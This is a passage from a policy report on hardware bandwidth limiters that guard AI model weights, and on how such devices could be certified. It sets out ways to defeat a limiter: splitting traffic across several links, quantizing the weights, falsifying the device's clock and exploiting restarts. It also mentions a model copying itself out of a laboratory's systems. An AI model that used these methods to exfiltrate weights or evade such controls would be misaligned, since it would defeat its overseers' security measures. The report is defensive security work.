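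Guo and Tomlinson consider industrial spies, state-sponsored attackers and insiders, and count autonomous AI agents among the insiders. They recommend logs, continuous monitoring and compliance checks from the start of a project, but do not call for boundary devices to be evaluated. They conclude that AI data centre security lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices.

NIST took public comments from 27 July to 25 September 2026, and the rate-limiting sentence may change as a result. Guo and Tomlinson present the analysis as groundwork for later security guidelines. Even a final version would not give limiter manufacturers the detailed specification they need.

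The SL5 proposals could still influence those guidelines. In its agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security, NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for the lower level SL3, and a broader CAISI framework. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a mentor page from the research training programme MATS, describes work with NIST and laboratories on voluntary industry standards and mentions plans to design simple custom hardware where necessary.

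### A gateway for inspectors

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a different device for the edge of an AI cluster, one that would let one party to an agreement check how another uses its computers. The inspecting party would tap the cluster's cables, and a facility that protects the owner's secrets would later check the recorded traffic. The assumed attacker is the owner, who might run a forbidden workload and smuggle out the results.

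Checks on recorded data can miss signals that aren't in the data. The owner might send information by varying the delay between packets, using unused fields in the packet headers, or altering the electrical or optical signal itself. The proposed Secure Gateway Device removes these variations. It uses passive optical splitters where needed and does not depend on any processor that both sides must trust.

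A laboratory that buys a limiter to protect itself has less reason to evade it, but an intruder inside its enclave could use the same methods. A limiter that counts only the bits in each packet would miss a message encoded in the packets' timing. Timing signals are probably too slow to carry a whole set of weights, but they could carry an encryption key. A precise requirement for the limiter would have to specify whether the cap includes them.

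### Proposals, drafts and binding rules

None of these documents obliges a private laboratory to install anything:

| Document | Property at the boundary | Attacker | Evidence | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Hardware cap on data leaving weight enclaves | The most capable states | Exfiltration tests | The laboratory | Non-profit proposal |
| RAND | One-way hardware and verified protocols | The most advanced states | Formal verification | Nobody named in the summary | Research proposal |
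| Guo and Tomlinson | Optional rate limits on gateways | Spies, states and insiders | Logs and compliance checks | Not specified | Official draft |
| Foundation for American Innovation | New points of inspection and enforcement | States and sophisticated insiders | Left to future overlays | Left to future standards | Think-tank analysis |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* | No hidden signals on monitored cables | The cluster's owner | Checks on recorded traffic | The inspecting side, through a protected facility | Research proposal |

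NIST's document is voluntary for organizations outside government, and US federal agencies may already use the draft. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve. The NCDSMO's rules govern cross-domain products in those systems.

A voluntary standard can become binding if a regulator adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract. In either case, the standard would need a clearer test than "hardware-enforced", because the laboratory and its customer could disagree about whether a programmable network card qualifies.

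### Laboratories' part in the work

Security staff from leading laboratories helped develop the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others. They add that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. The list also doesn't show that their employers have installed limiters.

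*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, states that current best practices at leading AI developers do not reach SL5. Without a change of course, according to the page, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5. A laboratory below SL5 could still have installed an outbound limit, since SL5 requires much more than that.

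An outsider judging a laboratory's claim that it limits outbound bandwidth would need to know where the limit applies, how high it is and whether an administrator can raise it in software. A limit on the main internet connection, for example, would not cover a separate link to a backup site.

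## Whether an existing scheme could certify a bandwidth limiter for an AI laboratory

Outsiders would have more reason to believe a laboratory's claim about its outbound bandwidth limit if an independent body had tested the limiter. No existing scheme is ready to do this for a private AI laboratory. Common Criteria comes closest for the device itself, but only inspections like those at nuclear plants would cover the whole site.

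The limiter is hypothetical. The calculations and the comparison of schemes are this report's own, based on the schemes' published rules, and no certifying body has endorsed them.

### Two terabytes at one megabit per second

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limiter lets 1 million bits leave per second. A thief using the whole link needs 16 million seconds, about 185 days, to copy the weights. If the laboratory has eight such links, the thief can send a different eighth of the weights through each and finish in about 23 days, even though every limiter works as certified.

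The rates of limiters add up, so a certificate for one limiter doesn't bound the total rate at which data can leave the site unless somebody also counts the links. Diodes avoid this problem because any number of them together still carry nothing back.

The thief may not need all 16 trillion bits. Developers often store weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per weight instead of 16, to make a model cheaper to run, and the model usually keeps most of its ability. A thief who reduced the precision inside the enclave could copy the weights out in 46 days through one link, or in under six days through eight. The laboratory should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

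### The claim an evaluator would test

The claim for a limiter is that no input, however an attacker constructs it, makes more than the stated rate leave. To make this precise, let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the number of bits that leave during the *T* seconds after time *t*. For every input and every choice of *t* and *T*,

*L*(*t*, *T*) ≤ *R* × *T* + *B*,

where *R* is the cap and *B* is a small allowance for bursts. Without the allowance, a device that sends data in packets would break the rule with every packet.

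In the same notation, the claim for a diode is that *L* is always zero in the forbidden direction. An evaluator can establish this by showing that no return path exists. A limiter has a return path by design, so the evaluator has to show that the limiter always restricts traffic on that path, even under attack or after a fault.

The device normally needs a clock to enforce a limit in bits per second. If an intruder makes the clock run ten times too fast, 10 megabits leave per second and the copying takes about 18 days. An intruder could easily give a false time to a limiter that gets the time over a network. A limiter with its own oscillator is harder to influence, but evaluators should still try by heating it, cooling it and varying its supply voltage.

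An intruder can also exploit the burst allowance. Suppose *B* is 100 megabits and the limiter loses its count whenever it restarts. An intruder who can restart it every ten seconds gets a new allowance each time, which again averages 10 megabits per second. The site must therefore keep people and programs in the enclave from controlling the limiter's power supply, just as the Fox diode's owner must keep the downstream network from controlling the diode's.

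Data will often reach the limiter faster than the limiter can send them on, so the device needs a buffer. Evaluators would flood the buffer to check that the device discards the overflow or stops, and never sends the excess data on at full speed. They would also have to agree with the manufacturer on whether packet headers and timing signals count towards the cap. The limiter could remove timing signals by sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals, using padding when it has no data to send.

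A manufacturer could avoid some of these problems by making the link physically slow. According to a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948, a channel with random noise can carry at most

*C* = *F* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second, where *F* is the width of the frequency band in hertz and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If a filter passes 100 kilohertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, *C* is just under 1 megabit per second. An intruder who raised that ratio to a million would only double the rate. The part that enforces this cap needs no clock or firmware, so evaluators could concentrate on measuring the filter and the noise. They would have to allow a margin, because real filters let some higher frequencies through.

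### Tampering, updates and the supply chain

A laboratory may want a limiter with an adjustable cap. If the laboratory starts keeping a 200-gigabyte model in the enclave, someone could copy the whole model out in about 18 days under the original cap, so it needs a lower one. But anyone who can lower an adjustable cap can probably raise it. The evaluator would have to show that nobody can change the setting over the enclave's network, that a change requires two people with physical access, and that the device records the change. Manufacturers could instead sell limiters with fixed ratings, as they do fuses. Changing the cap would then mean replacing the device, which an inspector could see.

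A limiter with firmware would face the same patching dilemma as version 5.1 of the guard. The evaluator would also need evidence that the limiter rejects unsigned updates and old versions with known flaws. Fixed circuitry needs no patches, but a serious flaw in it would mean replacing every unit.

Evaluators can't try every pattern of data that might trigger a hidden function, so they would need the circuit drawings, evidence about the factory, and sample units to take apart. The laboratory could also install two limiters from different suppliers in series, as the SL5 draft requires for encryptors. The slower one determines the rate, so an attacker would have to subvert both. The second limiter adds much less protection if both contain the same compromised chip.

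An evaluator who sees only the device also can't rule out another cable around it.

### Four routes to approval

| Route | Can a private laboratory use it? | Technical fit | Likely time | Credibility against a state attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCDSMO testing | Only with a government sponsor | Partial; the public outline has no requirement on data rates | Two to five years for a new product | High, but the results are secret |
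| Common Criteria with a new protection profile | Yes, through the manufacturer | Good for the device; the site remains an assumption | About a year, plus the time to write the profile | Depends on the depth of the attack tests |
| UK-style assurance | Yes, through the manufacturer | Good, because the manufacturer can propose new claims | Several months, judging by one product | Low under the current service, which assumes common attackers |
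| Inspection of the operator | Only if a regulator has the power to inspect | Good for the site, poor for hidden flaws in the device | Short for each device, but years to set up | Depends on the inspectors |

A private laboratory can't use NCDSMO testing without a government sponsor, so it would have to find an agency that also needs a bandwidth limiter.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, calls for a plan that should include advanced AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". An agency that commissions such a facility might sponsor a limiter for its own weights. A private laboratory could then try to buy the same limiter, but it would have no right to see the test report.

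NSPM-11 also directs the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026. These may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, better security for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. NSA engineers could examine a laboratory's limiter under such a partnership, but the memorandum does not provide for a certificate. A separate provision calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems. Evaluators of limiters might eventually use these methods, if the government does not classify them.

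Even with a sponsor, a bandwidth limiter would be a poor technical fit for Raise the Bar, which relies heavily on content filters. A limiter restricts how fast data passes, whatever the data contains. NSPM-12's wording on "alternative technical solutions" might cover the device, but the NCDSMO would have to decide how to test it.

A manufacturer can apply for a Common Criteria certificate without a government sponsor. The standard's catalogue already contains suitable requirements. FRU_RSA.1 limits how much of a resource a user can consume over a stated period, and FDP_IFF.3 limits the capacity of illicit information flows. A protection profile for limiters could combine these with requirements for physical protection, a reliable clock and a safe state after failure. It should also require the manufacturer to state the combined rate of several units, so that a buyer doesn't overlook it.

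In the United States, NIAP would have to approve the profile and accept deeper attack tests than it usually requires, because basic tests would reveal little about how well a limiter would resist a foreign intelligence service. Elsewhere a manufacturer could write its own security target, but it could then leave out attacks that its product might not withstand. The table's estimate of about a year comes from the Data Guard evaluation. The INTEGRITY-178B evaluation took longer, partly because the laboratory had to develop new test methods, and a limiter could also require new methods.

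Somebody would also have to maintain the profile. If only a few AI laboratories buy limiters, governments and manufacturers may not want to pay for this maintenance.

Under UK-style assurance, the manufacturer could propose the claim about *R* and *B*, and a test laboratory could report where the evidence falls short. The laboratory might warn, for example, that an intruder with access to eight links could take a compressed copy in under six days. That would help a buyer more than a pass. However, Cyber Resilience Testing would need new claims and would have to assume stronger attackers, and the UK's tailored evaluations need a government customer.

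An inspector who traces every cable at the operator's site, as staff at a nuclear plant should, would find all eight links and any cable that bypasses the limiters. The inspector needs legal access to the site. The NRC has such access to nuclear plants because it licenses them.

Export licences have provided similar access at some AI sites abroad. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, describes a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, whose security design follows the conditions of a US export licence. The Commerce Department approved the firm as the outside security consultant there. The government thus approves the inspector and sets the conditions, without having to certify each device. But a US laboratory doesn't need an export licence to run chips at home, so the department can't use one to impose such conditions. The consultancy also acknowledges that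 the few existing examples depended on individually negotiated licences.

### The NSA's programme for commercial components

The NSA already has a way of approving commercial equipment to protect classified data. Its programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), separates approval of components from approval of the systems that agencies build with them. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* sets out the procedure for a component:

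1. The manufacturer builds the product to an approved US protection profile.
2. A commercial laboratory evaluates it under Common Criteria, and NIAP certifies it. The product also needs a FIPS certificate for its cryptography.
3. The manufacturer signs an agreement with the NSA and promises to fix vulnerabilities promptly.
4. The NSA adds the product to its components list.

The NSA publishes a "capability package" for the system, with a general design and configuration rules. An agency builds its own version from listed components and tests it. The agency's authorizing official then signs a registration form, accepts the risk, and sends the NSA a compliance checklist and network diagrams. The NSA must approve any departure from the package. It normally acknowledges a registration for one year, and the agency must then register again under the latest version of the package.

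A private laboratory can't use CSfC to approve a limiter. The programme's customers are US government agencies, and all four of its packages use layers of encryption to protect data in transit or in storage. None limits how much data may leave a network.

CSfC is still a better model for limiters than a certificate for the device alone. A package for weight enclaves could require two limiters from different suppliers in series on each link and set a maximum for the site's total outbound rate. The eight links would appear on the network diagram, which the laboratory would have to update every year. This would depend on the laboratory drawing the diagram honestly, since the NSA reviews documents that the customer agency submits. Someone would also have to do the authorizing official's job. Under the SL5 draft, that would probably be the company's own security chief, who may be under pressure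 to approve the system.

NSA advertises that agencies can field these systems "in months, not years". That speed depends on using components that are already listed, so the first limiter would have to wait for a profile and an evaluation.

### The NSA's role under the June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the NSA a large role, but that role concerns AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The agency also takes part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and helps design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

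The order contains nothing about testing or approving a laboratory's network equipment. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for new models. This clause concerns models, so it doesn't forbid a rule about limiters, but the order provides no basis for one either.

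The framework might contain security conditions for developers, but it was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Any condition on outbound links would apply only to developers who volunteer. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

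### Auditors under state law and the White House accord

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is more relevant to a bandwidth limiter. From January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every year, an independent auditor must check each company's compliance and assess its internal controls.

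Illinois's audit provisions cover hardware only indirectly, through the company's own commitments. If a laboratory states in its framework that hardware caps every outbound link at 1 megabit per second, the auditor has a reason to check and can demand all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include test reports and network diagrams. The provisions do not require a hardware test or expertise in electronics, and the company can remove sensitive security details from the published report.

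A failure of the limiter might also remain secret, because a developer must report theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. They must meet independence rules and give the audited company a signed report. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for auditing whether AI systems and models comply with state law, the journalist Richard Ramos reports. The registry could help a laboratory choose an independent auditor, but being listed would not show that the auditor can find a second light source or a false clock.

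In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is not a law, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to prevent models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. A company could count a bandwidth limiter among them, since it would slow a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. The quoted text doesn't mention limiters or theft of weights by outsiders.

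Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and could use those meetings to write a specification for limiters, but the accord's focus on models makes this less likely. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio complains that most discussions of AI governance neglect the environments in which the systems run. He was talking about government agencies, but his criticism applies equally to a laboratory's outbound links.

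### Approval times and network rebuilds

A new US cross-domain product may take two to five years to reach approval. A laboratory that rebuilds its internal network every 18 months would rebuild it one to three times in that period. If the limiter had to match the latest internal equipment, it could be obsolete before it was approved.

A limiter should go out of date more slowly than that. Because it sends only 1 megabit per second, it can use an old, slow connection however fast the cluster becomes. Its certificate could remain useful through several rebuilds of the cluster, as long as the laboratory kept the same type of connection at the enclave's boundary.

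The count of links would go out of date sooner. Engineers might add another link during a rebuild, or forget to remove a temporary cable. With inspections every three years, as at US nuclear plants, a laboratory could build and replace an entire network between visits. Annual registration, as in CSfC, would probably catch most rebuilds, but checking after every change to the boundary would be safer.

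### Who should approve the limiter, if anyone

The best argument for government testing is that the NSA knows more than a private laboratory about how states attack hardware. In NSPM-11, the White House argues for partnerships, including support for joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". The same reasoning supports government tests, because a private evaluator can't look for a technique that only intelligence agencies know about. But government testers may not be able to disclose what they looked for, so outsiders would have to trust the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to similar secrecy in the government's framework for reviewing models and insists that the framework must be public.

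Alvarez & Marsal argues for a permanent role for outside security consultants and declares its financial interest in the idea. A private inspector could visit a laboratory that has no government sponsor and check the limiters together with the cables around them. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that the accord resembles the way organizations already manage financial and cybersecurity risks, with internal controls, evaluation of those controls, and reports to the board. He added that auditors need access to the underlying records. For a limiter, these would include circuit drawings, maintenance logs and an up-to-date map of every link. The main weakness is that the laboratory pays the auditor. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's results, but a company can still look for a more lenient auditor the following year.

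The Trump administration argues against new AI regulation in general. In its June order it warns against stifling innovation, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Neither source addresses bandwidth limiters, but the argument applies quite well to a simple device. A laboratory has a strong commercial motive to protect its weights, and its engineers can measure a slow link themselves. A laboratory that had to wait for a certificate might leave a fast link in place for another year. US nuclear plants already use diodes without government approval of each model.

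A laboratory with only a commercial motive to protect its model may spend less on the limiter than the public would want, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company if a foreign state stole the model and used it for cyberattacks. Government agencies and other outsiders would also have only the laboratory's own measurements to rely on.
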